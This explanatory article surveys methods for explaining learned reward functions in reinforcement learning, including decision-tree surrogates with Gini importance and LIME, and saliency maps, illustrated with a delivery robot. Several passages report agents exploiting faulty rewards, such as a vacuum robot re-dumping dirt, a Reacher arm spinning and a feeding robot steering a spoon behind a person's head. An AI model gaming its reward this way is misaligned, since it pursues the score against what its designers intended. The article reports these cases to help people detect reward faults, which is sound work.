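# Explaining reward functions in Markov decision processes with classifiers, and the limits of such explanations

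## Reward functions and the reasons to explain them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring its actions. Over many attempts, the agent changes its behaviour to increase its total score. The reward function is the rule that produces the scores. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but for many tasks they now have a program learn it from people's behaviour or judgements. The result is usually a neural network that nobody can read. Explaining a reward function means telling people which features of a situation raise or lower the score, so that they can compare the explanation with what they wanted.

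### A delivery robot

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of sequential choice. Take an office robot on a grid of 20 squares. It starts out holding a parcel for a desk three moves away along the bottom row, and a vase stands on the second square of that route. The MDP for this robot has five parts:

- The states are the situations that can arise. A state here records the robot's square, whether it holds the parcel and whether the vase is whole, which makes 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations.
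- The actions are single moves up, down, left and right.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, for every state and action. Driving onto the vase's square breaks the vase one time in ten.
- The reward function gives +1 to the transition in which the parcel reaches the desk, -1 to the transition in which the vase breaks, and 0 to every other transition.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Here it is 0.9.

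A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run from the start to the delivery, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, and an optimal policy maximizes it.

The direct route delivers the parcel on the third move, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81, but has a one-in-ten risk of losing 0.9 on the second move, so its expected return is 0.72. A detour through the next row takes five moves and spares the vase, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The optimal robot therefore takes the direct route and risks breaking the vase, which may not be what the reward's designer intended. The best route can change even when the reward function stays the same. The detour would win if the vase broke more than about 17% of the time, or, with γ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, at any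 risk above 2%.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) adopts the convention that a reward may depend on a state, on a state and an action, or on a whole transition (state, action and next state), but not on earlier history. Suppose a robot receives a reward of -1 for breaking a vase. It receives the -1 once if the reward is attached to the transition in which the vase breaks, but again on every later move if the reward is attached to the state "vase broken". A bonus for the third delivery of the day would require the state to include a count of deliveries, since the reward can't depend on history.

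### Where reward functions come from

The robot's reward function is short enough to write by hand, but it leaves out things people care about. Blocking a fire door scores 0, and so does running over somebody's foot. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) list such omissions among the ways handwritten objectives fail, along with quirks that the agent can exploit. For example, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a vacuum robot, rewarded for cleaning up dirt, that does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

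Reward learning is meant to avoid this by inferring the reward function from people. The oldest form covered here is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Driving is a standard example, because a good driver balances several aims and would struggle to write down the exact trade-off. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng instead let the expert drive and treat the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features. IRL is inherently ambiguous because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

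People can also compare instead of demonstrating. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, describe the usual loop:

1. The current agent acts, and the program stores short clips of its behaviour.
2. A person sees two clips and picks the better one.
3. The program adjusts a reward model, normally a neural network, so that the picks become likely under it.
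4. The agent trains on the updated rewards, and the loop starts again.

Step 3 usually links rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards in clip A sum to R(A) and those in clip B sum to R(B), the model gives the probability that the person prefers A as exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))). For example, if clip A shows a clean delivery, for a sum of 1, and clip B shows only a vase breaking, for a sum of -1, the probability is about 0.88. If the sums are equal, it is 0.5. Training searches for the rewards that best account for all the recorded choices.

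*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections as evidence that one behaviour is better than another. For example, when a person stops the robot in front of the vase, the stopped run counts as better than what would have happened if the robot had continued.

A person can still read a reward function that is a weighted sum of named features. That is no longer possible when nobody can list the right features in advance and the model has to work from raw input. Michaud and colleagues trained reward models for Atari video games that take in four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and return a single number. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in robotics, models that score a robot from camera images and a written instruction are increasingly replacing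 handwritten rewards. An engineer can print every weight in such a network and still not know whether it penalises broken vases.

### Why explain the reward and not only the policy

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning is about the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the policy as a whole, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action. It has no separate category for explaining the reward function, though there are several reasons to explain it.

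One reason to explain reward functions is that objectives may be simpler than the means of reaching them. In an example Michaud and colleagues borrow from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You can predict that the car will end up at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. The delivery robot is a small example of the same gap, since its reward function has two rules and its policy has to cover 80 states. Ng and Russell had made the general claim much earlier. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Michaud and colleagues also expect the gap to widen, because agents become more capable while human objectives stay about as complicated as they are.

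This argument is plausible, but it has not been tested by measurement, and it applies more to objectives than to the networks that stand in for them. A network fitted to the robot's two rules may not contain those rules in any form a person could find. Michaud and colleagues themselves think human objectives are too complicated to write down. The argument does support the view that a fault in the reward may be easier to find by looking at the reward than by working back from a policy.

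The second reason has firmer support. Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the policy act. If the delivery robot then stops halfway down the corridor, the cause may be a wrong reward or failed training. Michaud and colleagues point out that test runs often don't show which. Jenner and Gleave (2022) add in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that training a policy can take a great deal of computation, which makes it a slow way to compare several candidate rewards.

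Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because an agent can behave well even when its learned reward function is flawed. McKinney and colleagues froze learned reward functions, trained new agents on them from scratch, and scored those agents by the true reward, which the researchers knew because they had set the tasks. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the original agent ran better the more it practised during reward learning, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. The researchers suspect that the skilled agent produced mostly good clips, so the reward model was trained on too few examples of the clumsy behaviour with which every new agent begins. Their preferences were synthetic and their tasks simple, and extra practice had no significant effect of this kind in their small tabular environments.

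Luo and colleagues found that training a robot on a learned reward model can make both success and a particular kind of failure more common. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model named Robometer. Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of runs and failed by opening the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised successes by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. Neither the success rate nor Robometer's overall accuracy would have revealed the problem. Successes rose with both rewards, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. But it scored a random success above a wrong-drawer failure only about 54%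 of the time, where 50% is chance. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

The third reason to explain a reward function is that people can check it before any agent trains on it, while mistakes are still easy to fix. In a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. They used only the scores Robometer gave to runs of a policy not yet trained on the reward. Training then raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but not in the other two.

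Their check compares average scores and involves no explanation, which makes it a serious competitor to the methods in the coming sections. But it depends on somebody having thought to score "wrong object" failures separately. An explanation might help earlier, by suggesting what to look for. Michaud and colleagues describe a car that learns its reward from a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the learned reward comes to favour braking when the light is on. Few people would think to test for that, but anyone who saw the light high on a list of influential features would ask why it was there.

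Early checking matters more when the reward will be reused in environments that behave differently from the one where it was learned. Jenner and Gleave note that such reuse is a major motive for learning a reward instead of a policy, and nobody can train and test a policy in every such environment. Nor can people compare the learned reward with a correct one, because they turn to reward learning when they don't have a correct one.

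The policy is still worth studying, because training can go wrong even with a good reward, and an agent may learn a goal that differs from the reward it was trained on.

### Kinds of explanation

Two distinctions from the wider field also apply to rewards. The first is when the explanation becomes available. Saulières, writing about policies, calls an explanation intrinsic if the model is built to be readable, as a set of rules is, and post-hoc if it is produced after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. The delivery robot's handwritten reward has an intrinsic explanation. A network trained on office workers' comparisons would need a post-hoc one, perhaps through a surrogate, which is a simple model fitted to the network's outputs that people can read instead of the network.

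The other distinction is scope. A global explanation covers the whole reward function. In the robot example, the reward depends on the parcel and the vase, and the robot's exact square matters only through its effect on them. A local explanation covers one output, for instance that this transition scored -1 because the vase was whole before it and broken after. A feature that hardly matters overall may decide the reward in a few rare states, and those may be the states where a mistake does serious harm.

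Researchers have taken three approaches to making reward functions easier to understand. In 2019, Jacob Russell (not the Stuart Russell who worked with Ng and with Michaud) and Eugene Santos proposed fitting a simple classifier to the reward function and reading the classifier. Others examine the reward function directly. Michaud and colleagues measure how its output responds to changes in the input, while Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, contrast two courses of behaviour and the rewards each receives. The third approach is to give the reward a more readable form from the start. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the reward model sorts transitions into good, unsafe and neutral, and each class has a fixed reward.

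These approaches differ on four questions. How closely must a simple model match the reward before people can rely on it? What can people infer about behaviour from even a perfectly legible reward function, given that very different rewards can lead to the same policy? Do people who receive such explanations find the faults? Does the reward function show what the trained agent values, or only what its trainers scored?

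## Fitting a classifier to the reward and reading it

An engineer who can't read a reward function can still run it on thousands of transitions and record the reward for each one. In *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (FLAIRS 2019), Russell and Santos proposed treating this record as an ordinary data set. The engineer fits a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, to predict the rewards from features of the situation, then looks at which features the tree depends on.

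This description of the method comes from later papers. Michaud and colleagues give the fullest summary and call the method the closest work to their own. By their account, Russell and Santos fit decision trees to a given reward function, then use Gini importance and LIME, two standard measures of how much a feature matters, to find the globally and locally important features. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) classes the method as post-hoc feature importance analysis. These summaries are a sentence or two long and contain no formulas or results, so the formulas for the individual steps are the textbook ones, and the numbers come from the delivery robot as an illustration.

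### From rewards to labelled examples

The engineer first has to choose which transitions to score. The delivery robot has 80 states and four actions, so she could score all 320 combinations. In a bigger task, she would have to score a sample. Jenner and Gleave faced the same choice when they tested a different way of simplifying rewards. In small grid worlds, they gave every possible transition equal weight. Mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, has infinitely many possible transitions, so they looked at the rewards along an expert's runs.

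Runs by a competent agent can hide a fault in the reward model. Suppose a reward model, trained on office workers' comparisons, returns +1 whenever the robot enters the desk's square, with or without the parcel. The robot always sets out with the parcel, so in ordinary runs it enters the square and delivers at the same time. No classifier fitted only to those runs could reveal which of the two events earns the reward. The sample has to include some transitions in which the robot arrives without the parcel, even if the engineer must set them up artificially.

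She also has to choose the features. For the robot, these could be whether the parcel reached the desk in this transition, whether the vase broke, and the robot's row and column. The reward function need not use the same features. A reward model may work from camera images while the tree works from a simulator's record of where every object was. Using the simulator's record makes a short tree possible, because a tree that tested single pixels would be about as hard to read as the network. But the tree can only pick out features that are in the table. If the reward model's output depends on the colour of the carpet and the table has no column for it, the tree will either miss the effect or attribute it to another column that varies with the carpet.

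A classifier predicts categories, so the engineer next has to turn the rewards into classes. The robot's handwritten reward takes only three values, which can serve as labels unchanged. A neural network trained to reproduce that reward would return numbers such as 0.97, 0.04 or -1.1, so the engineer would have to set cut-offs, say at -0.5 and 0.5, and label everything between them "0".

Some of the detail that the cut-offs remove is noise. Jenner and Gleave note that noise usually keeps a learned reward from being exactly sparse, even when the true reward is zero for almost every transition. A tree that reproduced this noise would be very large, and the engineer would learn little from it.

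But small differences can also determine what an agent does. Suppose the network returns 0.2 instead of 0 for every uneventful move. With a cut-off at 0.5, the label is still "0" and the tree looks perfect. But a robot that drives in circles forever collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + ..., which adds up to 2. Delivering the parcel ends the episode, and every route to the desk earns less than 2. The best policy under this reward is therefore never to deliver anything, which nobody could learn from the labels.

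Binning also discards the distance between classes. A standard classifier treats the labels only as names, so confusing "-1" with "+1" counts as one mistake, the same as confusing "-1" with "0".

An engineer who wants to keep the sizes of the rewards can fit a regression tree, which predicts numbers instead of labels. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) describes a similar choice for rewards that have the form of a tree from the start. One kind of leaf, the end point where the tree gives its answer, chooses a single value from a fixed list of rewards, and the other kind returns a number between a minimum and a maximum.

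### Growing the tree and ranking the features

The usual software grows a classification tree one test at a time. It looks for tests that produce groups with uniform labels, and it commonly measures the mixture in a group by the Gini impurity. If a fraction pₖ of the transitions in a group has label k, the impurity of the group is:

G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

This is the probability that two transitions, drawn at random from the group with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when every transition has the same label.

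Suppose the engineer scores 100 of the robot's transitions. Ninety get a reward of 0, eight get +1 for a delivery, and two get −1 for a broken vase. The impurity of the whole sample is 1 − (0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02²) = 0.1832.

The software tries the available tests and keeps the one that lowers the impurity most, counting each resulting group in proportion to its size. If a test splits a group of nₜ transitions, out of n in the whole sample, into a left group and a right group, it removes this much impurity:

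(nₜGₜ − n_L G_L − n_R G_R) / n

Testing whether the parcel reached the desk puts the eight deliveries in their own group, which has an impurity of 0. The other 92 transitions, 90 zeros and two breakages, have an impurity of 0.0425. Multiplying by 92/100 gives 0.0391, so the delivery test reduces impurity by 0.1441. Testing for a broken vase first would reduce it by only 0.0363, so the delivery test goes at the top of the tree. A vase test on the remaining 92 transitions then separates the two breakages from the zeros and removes the last 0.0391.

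The finished tree predicts a reward of +1 if the parcel reaches the desk. Otherwise, it predicts -1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't. These predictions match all 100 transitions.

The Gini importance of a feature is the impurity removed by all the tests on that feature, divided by the impurity removed by the whole tree. Delivery gets 0.1441 / 0.1832, or 0.79, and the vase gets 0.21. The robot's row and column get 0, because the tree never tests them. A tree with hundreds of tests is too large for anyone to take in, so a person would read this list of importances instead.

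A breakage and a delivery are each worth one point. The vase scores 0.21 in the list, about a quarter of the delivery's score, because only two transitions in the sample involve a breakage and eight involve a delivery. It is easy to mistake this difference in scores for a difference in reward.

Gini importance also has no sign. A faulty reward function that gave +5 for every broken vase would divide the sample into the same groups of 90, 8 and 2, and the vase's importance would again be 0.21. The engineer has to look at the leaves of the tree to see whether the reward for breaking a vase is positive or negative.

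The importances also don't reflect the size of a reward once the rewards have become labels. If the penalty for breaking the vase were -10 instead of -1, the classification tree and its importances would stay the same, although the robot's best route would change. (With the other numbers as before, any penalty larger than about 1.7 makes the detour optimal.) A regression tree's importances would change, because it normally chooses tests that reduce the variance of the rewards. With a penalty of -1, they are 0.80 for delivery and 0.20 for the vase, very close to the classifier's. With a penalty of -10, they are 0.04 for delivery and 0.96 for the vase. So if the rewards vary a lot in size, it would help an engineer to fit both kinds of tree.

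### Explaining one transition at a time

Gini importance gives only a global explanation. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one case at a time. It makes altered copies of the case, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights on those features are the explanation.

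LIME's objective is to choose, from a family of simple models G, the model g that minimizes:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, x is the case to explain, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features that g uses. The function πₓ gives each altered copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x, normally πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. The loss L adds up the squared errors of the simple model with those weights:

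L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Take a transition in which the robot delivers the parcel and the vase doesn't break. A simplified version of LIME could switch each of these two facts on or off, which gives four cases. Suppose the width is such that every switch halves the weight:

| Case | Weight | Handwritten reward | Output of the fitted tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery, vase intact (the original) | 1 | +1 | +1 |
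| No delivery, vase intact | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery, vase breaks | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| No delivery, vase breaks | 0.25 | -1 | -1 |

The case with both events can't occur in the office, because the desk and the vase are on different squares. The handwritten reward is still defined for this case if its program adds up the two rules, which gives 0. A weighted sum then fits all four rewards exactly, with a weight of +1 for delivery and -1 for the vase. Unlike Gini importance, these weights show the direction of each effect. Switching the row or the column doesn't affect the reward, so both get a weight of 0.

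Methods that change features one by one often produce impossible cases of this kind. Wehner and colleagues point out this problem in explanations that alter single states, and avoid it by comparing stretches of behaviour that the agent could carry out.

LIME can also explain labels. The black box then returns the probability of a class, and LIME explains each class separately. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies this to policies, treating each state as a list of facts about the environment and each available action as a class. With the robot's three reward labels, the engineer would get a set of weights for each of "+1", "0" and "-1", and would normally read the set for the transition's actual label.

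An explanation like this covers only one transition. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) similarly criticizes LIME and several similar techniques, when applied to agents, for explaining the current decision but not the decision-making process as a whole. Russell and Santos's combination answers that criticism at least partly, because the tree gives the overall explanation that LIME lacks.

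### Comparing the two orderings

Finally, the engineer checks the explanation by ranking the features globally by Gini importance and locally by the absolute value of their LIME weights. According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos claim that people can trust the features as explanations of the reward function if the two rankings are well correlated.

A common way to measure the agreement of two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n features, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i, then without ties the coefficient is:

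ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when the two orderings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a learned version of the robot's reward depends slightly on the robot's position, and the global ordering is delivery, vase, row, column. Near one transition, LIME ranks the vase first and delivery second. Only these two features have moved, by one place each, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Near another transition, LIME ranks the row first, which moves delivery and the vase down one place each. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 0.4.

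The claim makes some sense because the two methods can go wrong for different reasons. A tree fitted to the whole sample can be too coarse, while a LIME explanation can rely on an unusual neighbourhood or unrealistic altered copies. If both methods still rank the same features highest, the ranking is less likely to be an accident of either one.

Low agreement can be useful too. The correlation of 0.4 would lead the engineer to check a place where the row matters more than the parcel, and she might find that the reward model has a quirk in one corridor. Since LIME gives a separate ordering for every transition, she can look at the spread of the correlations as well as their average. A high average could include a few transitions with very low agreement, and a serious fault in the reward could be in those.

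High agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods may miss the same thing, such as a feature left out of the table.

### Details that the summaries leave open

It isn't clear whether Russell and Santos explained a neural network. Wehner and colleagues say they imitated a neural network with a decision tree, but elsewhere in the same paper credit only Michaud and colleagues with trying to interpret deep, learned reward functions. Both statements could be true if, for example, the network copied a reward that somebody had already written down. Michaud and colleagues believed in 2020 that they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. Their belief doesn't settle the question, because fitting a decision tree is a general technique that works on both networks and handwritten rules.

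The answer would affect how much we can conclude from the original work. Recovering the important features of a known reward is a sensible first test, but success there would not guarantee success at the harder task of finding an unknown fault in a reward model trained on human judgements.

Russell and Santos's use of Gini importance suggests that they treated rewards as classes, because Gini impurity is a measure for class labels. This isn't conclusive, because widely used software also uses the name "Gini importance" for the corresponding variance-based measure in regression trees. Michaud and colleagues refer only to predicting the reward, which could mean predicting either a label or a number.

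The summaries also differ on what LIME was explaining, though neither wording is decisive. Michaud and colleagues mention Gini importance and LIME together, straight after the fitted trees, which could mean that Russell and Santos ran both on the trees. Jenner and Gleave list importance estimates "from a simple fitted global model and from LIME" as separate sources, which fits better with running LIME on the original reward.

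The table of four cases shows why this detail matters. The fitted tree gives the right reward for all 100 sampled transitions, but it returns +1 for the impossible case in which the robot delivers the parcel and breaks the vase at the same time, because it tests for delivery first and then doesn't check the vase. If LIME explains the tree instead of the handwritten reward, the weights for the delivery transition change from +1 to about +1.33 for delivery and from -1 to about -0.33 for the vase. For a transition in which the vase breaks and there is no delivery, LIME on the tree gives delivery a weight of 1.67 and the vase a weight of -0.67, although the broken vase is the only reason for the reward of -1.

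It also changes the agreement check. Running LIME on the handwritten reward puts delivery and the vase in a tie for first place. If tied features are given the average of their ranks, the correlation with the tree's ordering is 0.94. Running LIME on the tree puts delivery first and the vase second, and the correlation is 1. The check therefore gives a higher score to the version that doesn't use the original reward. An engineer who uses the method today should run LIME on the reward function itself, so that the two rankings at least come from different models.

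### The case for the method

The method's main advantage is that it needs only a way to run the reward function and a table of features. The reward function could be a neural network, a long program full of special cases, or a service on another company's computers that returns only scores. Gradient methods, such as the maps that Michaud and colleagues use, trace how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They need access to the inside of the network, and they don't apply to a program made of if-then rules.

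The method also takes little compute, since scoring transitions and fitting a tree involve no reinforcement learning. An engineer can fit trees to several candidate rewards on the same transitions and compare them. If one candidate's tree tests the parcel and another's tests the time of day, she has a reason to prefer the first.

The tree covers the whole sample, which matters most when the engineer doesn't know what she is looking for. Suppose the earlier reward model, which gives +1 for entering the desk's square, produces a sample of 100 transitions with 12 such entries, eight with the parcel and four without. Two transitions break the vase, for -1, and the other 86 get 0. If the table has a column for entering the square, the tree tests that column first, because it separates all 12 rewarded transitions, while the delivery column separates only eight. Entering the square gets an importance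 of 0.84, breaking the vase gets 0.16, and delivering the parcel gets 0. The engineer can find the fault by noticing that the parcel is missing from the explanation of a reward meant for delivering parcels.

A tree also gives her rules she can test. The rule "if the robot enters the desk's square, the reward is +1" predicts the reward for every such transition, so she can check it on new ones, whereas a vague explanation like "delivery matters most" is hard to show wrong.

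The weakness of this method is that the engineer reads the tree while the agent trains on the reward. Jenner and Gleave point out that the simplified model usually won't be equivalent to the original reward function, and Michaud and colleagues worry that it may miss faults in the original. The engineer can reduce this problem because she has both outputs for every transition in her sample. Suppose the tree matches a reward model on 970 of 1,000 transitions. She can check the other 30 by hand, and if most of them happen in the same corridor, or when a person is nearby, she can add a column for that and refit the tree.

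## Examining the reward function itself

Checking the mismatches between a tree and a reward model helps only if the sample contains some. The tree can match the model on every sampled transition and still differ from it on others, which an agent may well reach during training. Michaud and colleagues therefore left the network as it was and studied how its output responded to changes in the input.

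An engineer who examines the reward function directly can't be misled by an inaccurate copy of it. But she gives up the tree's short list of rules and has to piece together what the network computes from many separate observations.

### Gradients, blurring and hand-made inputs

Gradient saliency is the quickest of the three techniques that Michaud and colleagues used. It computes the derivative of the reward with respect to every number in a transition, ∂R/∂(s, a, s′), where s is the state before the action a and s′ is the state after it. If the states are images, the result is another image, called a saliency map. Bright pixels in the map mark where a slight change to the state would alter the reward a lot.

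A map of how the reward responds to slight changes can be misleading. Suppose a reward model penalises the delivery robot for being near the vase, with R = −exp(−d²), where d is the distance in squares. One square away, the derivative is 2d·exp(−d²) = 0.74, so the map shows that distance matters. On the vase's own square, the penalty is largest but the derivative is 0, so anyone who looked only at the map for that moment would conclude that distance was irrelevant.

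Occlusion maps measure the effect of larger changes to the input. A program blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the reward model's output changes. The blur removes information about exactly where an object is or, if the input is a series of frames, how it is moving. This suits Atari screens, where an object covers a block of pixels and no single pixel may matter much. For small grids, where each pixel is a square, Michaud and colleagues used gradients. They found that several other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, performed poorly.

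Counterfactual inputs are transitions that a researcher makes by hand to test a hypothesis, and they need not be possible in the environment. They take longer to make than maps, so Michaud and colleagues used the maps to form hypotheses and the counterfactual inputs to test them.

The experiments applied these methods to reward models trained on unusually accurate data. Each network learned by regression to predict the true reward for transitions from an expert's runs. Human comparisons are a much noisier source, so these networks should be closer to the true reward than most learned reward models.

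### A reward for hiding the goal

In the first environment, CoinFlipGoal, the agent moves around an 11 by 11 grid towards a goal block placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. To compute this properly, a program has to find the goal in s and then check whether the agent covers it in s′.

The saliency maps didn't fit that account. The gradient was far larger for the pixels of s′ than for those of s, so the network was hardly using the earlier image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, and returned 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in s′ and 1 if none was. In ordinary runs the shortcut gives the right answer every time, because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it. They then made transitions for which the two rules disagree:

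| Hand-made transition | Correct reward | Network's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No goal block in the grid | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

The first two results support the guess, and the third refines it. The network had in effect learned a penalty for visible goal blocks, plus a constant.

A decision tree fitted only to the expert's runs would have missed this fault, just as it would with the delivery robot that always carries its parcel. The tree would also expose the fault if the engineer added the hand-made transitions to her sample, along with a column for the number of visible goal blocks. The saliency map gave her a reason to add both, which she would otherwise have had to think of herself.

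The fault mattered less than one might expect. Michaud and colleagues built a second environment, TwoGoals, with a goal block in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, while the true values are 1 and 0. Agents trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave the highest reward, so the best behaviour was unchanged. An engineer would therefore have been wrong to reject the learned reward because its values differed from the true ones.

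The learned reward wouldn't work in every environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and get a true return of 0.

### The score display in Seaquest

In the Atari experiments, the true reward was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, blurring the ball usually changed the predicted reward most. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the most influential region was the score display.

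The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward from any change in those pixels, even if it can't read the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to predict the reward this way. Michaud and colleagues recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games, because a network that has found this shortcut may not have learned anything else about the game.

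They checked the maps by deleting the score from the screen. The Breakout model's predictions stayed correct, and the Seaquest model's became very noisy, as the maps had suggested. They also trained agents with and without the display, always using reward models that had learned with the score visible. The agents earned these returns on the true reward:

| Environment | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
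| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Hiding the score reduced the return of agents trained on the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although the Breakout reward model hadn't depended on the score. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, by 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout, so some of the loss was probably unrelated to the reward models. With one figure per condition and no measure of spread, the order of these drops could be due to chance. Still, these results are not evidence that the Seaquest model's dependence on the score particularly harmed its agent. The learned rewards were poor substitutes in any case, with returns between 35% and 58% of those achieved with the true reward.

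Michaud and colleagues call their maps conservative because they flag many irrelevant differences as well as the major ones. A map does not distinguish changes in output by their effect on the best policy. Doubling all the rewards or applying potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely.

### A small gradient that did serious harm

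Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found cases with the opposite outcome. They trained reward models on comparisons that a program generated from a known true reward, then trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. In one task, Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target. After 52,326 comparisons, the reward model picked the better of two new runs 96.6% of the time. But the arm trained on it learned to fold up and spin, and succeeded in only 10% of runs, against 82.7% for an arm trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the spinning arm a higher return than the arm trained on the true reward, 45.0 against 3.4, so failed training can't explain the spinning.

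Gradient saliency helped show what had gone wrong. The learned reward increased with the arm's vertical offset from the target, when it should have encouraged the arm to close the gap. It also increased slightly with joint speed. That gradient was small, but the spinning arm reached speeds far outside the usual range, so joint speed added a lot to the reward. An engineer who ranked the features by gradient alone could easily have overlooked it. She would also need to know how far an agent could push each feature, and Tien and colleagues could plot those ranges only because they had already trained the arm.

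They tested the diagnosis by removing the joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input, which made the arm much better at the task. The same remedy didn't help in a feeding task, where a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. Most training runs approached the mouth from the front, and the model had learned to favour a low signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth. Zero should have been the best value, but negative values scored higher, so the robot got more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. A list of important features wouldn't reveal this error, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is the feature a designer would hope to see at the top.

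In TwoGoals, no behaviour available to the agent earned more reward than going to a goal, whereas in Reacher the agent could earn more by spinning and learned to do so. A saliency map alone could not settle either case.

### Are saliency maps explanations?

Researchers had already used saliency maps to explain policies, often with little checking. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers, all based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

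Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own by altering the state of the game and drawing the maps again:

- In Breakout, the map is bright around a gap in the bricks, which seems to show that the agent aims for such tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, tunnel and all, the brightness changed. It depended heavily on where on the screen the tunnel was.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score is often as bright as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, while the maps stayed much the same.
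- Enemies in Amidar seemed to be brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship, and moving the enemies nearer or further away made almost no difference.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and can't be relied on as explanations. Its experiments concern policies, where a person has to connect a map to behaviour over many moves. A reward model returns one number for one transition, which makes it easier to say what a map implies and to test it. But people are just as tempted to invent an explanation for the highlighted regions.

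Michaud and colleagues have a good answer to this, because they used the maps much as Atrey and colleagues recommend. They based their claim about visible goal blocks on the hand-made transitions, which could have refuted it, and deleting the score from Seaquest was a similar test. But such a test only checks a guess that somebody has already made. Michaud and colleagues themselves warn that their methods could create a false sense of security, because the maps aren't guaranteed to reveal every fault.

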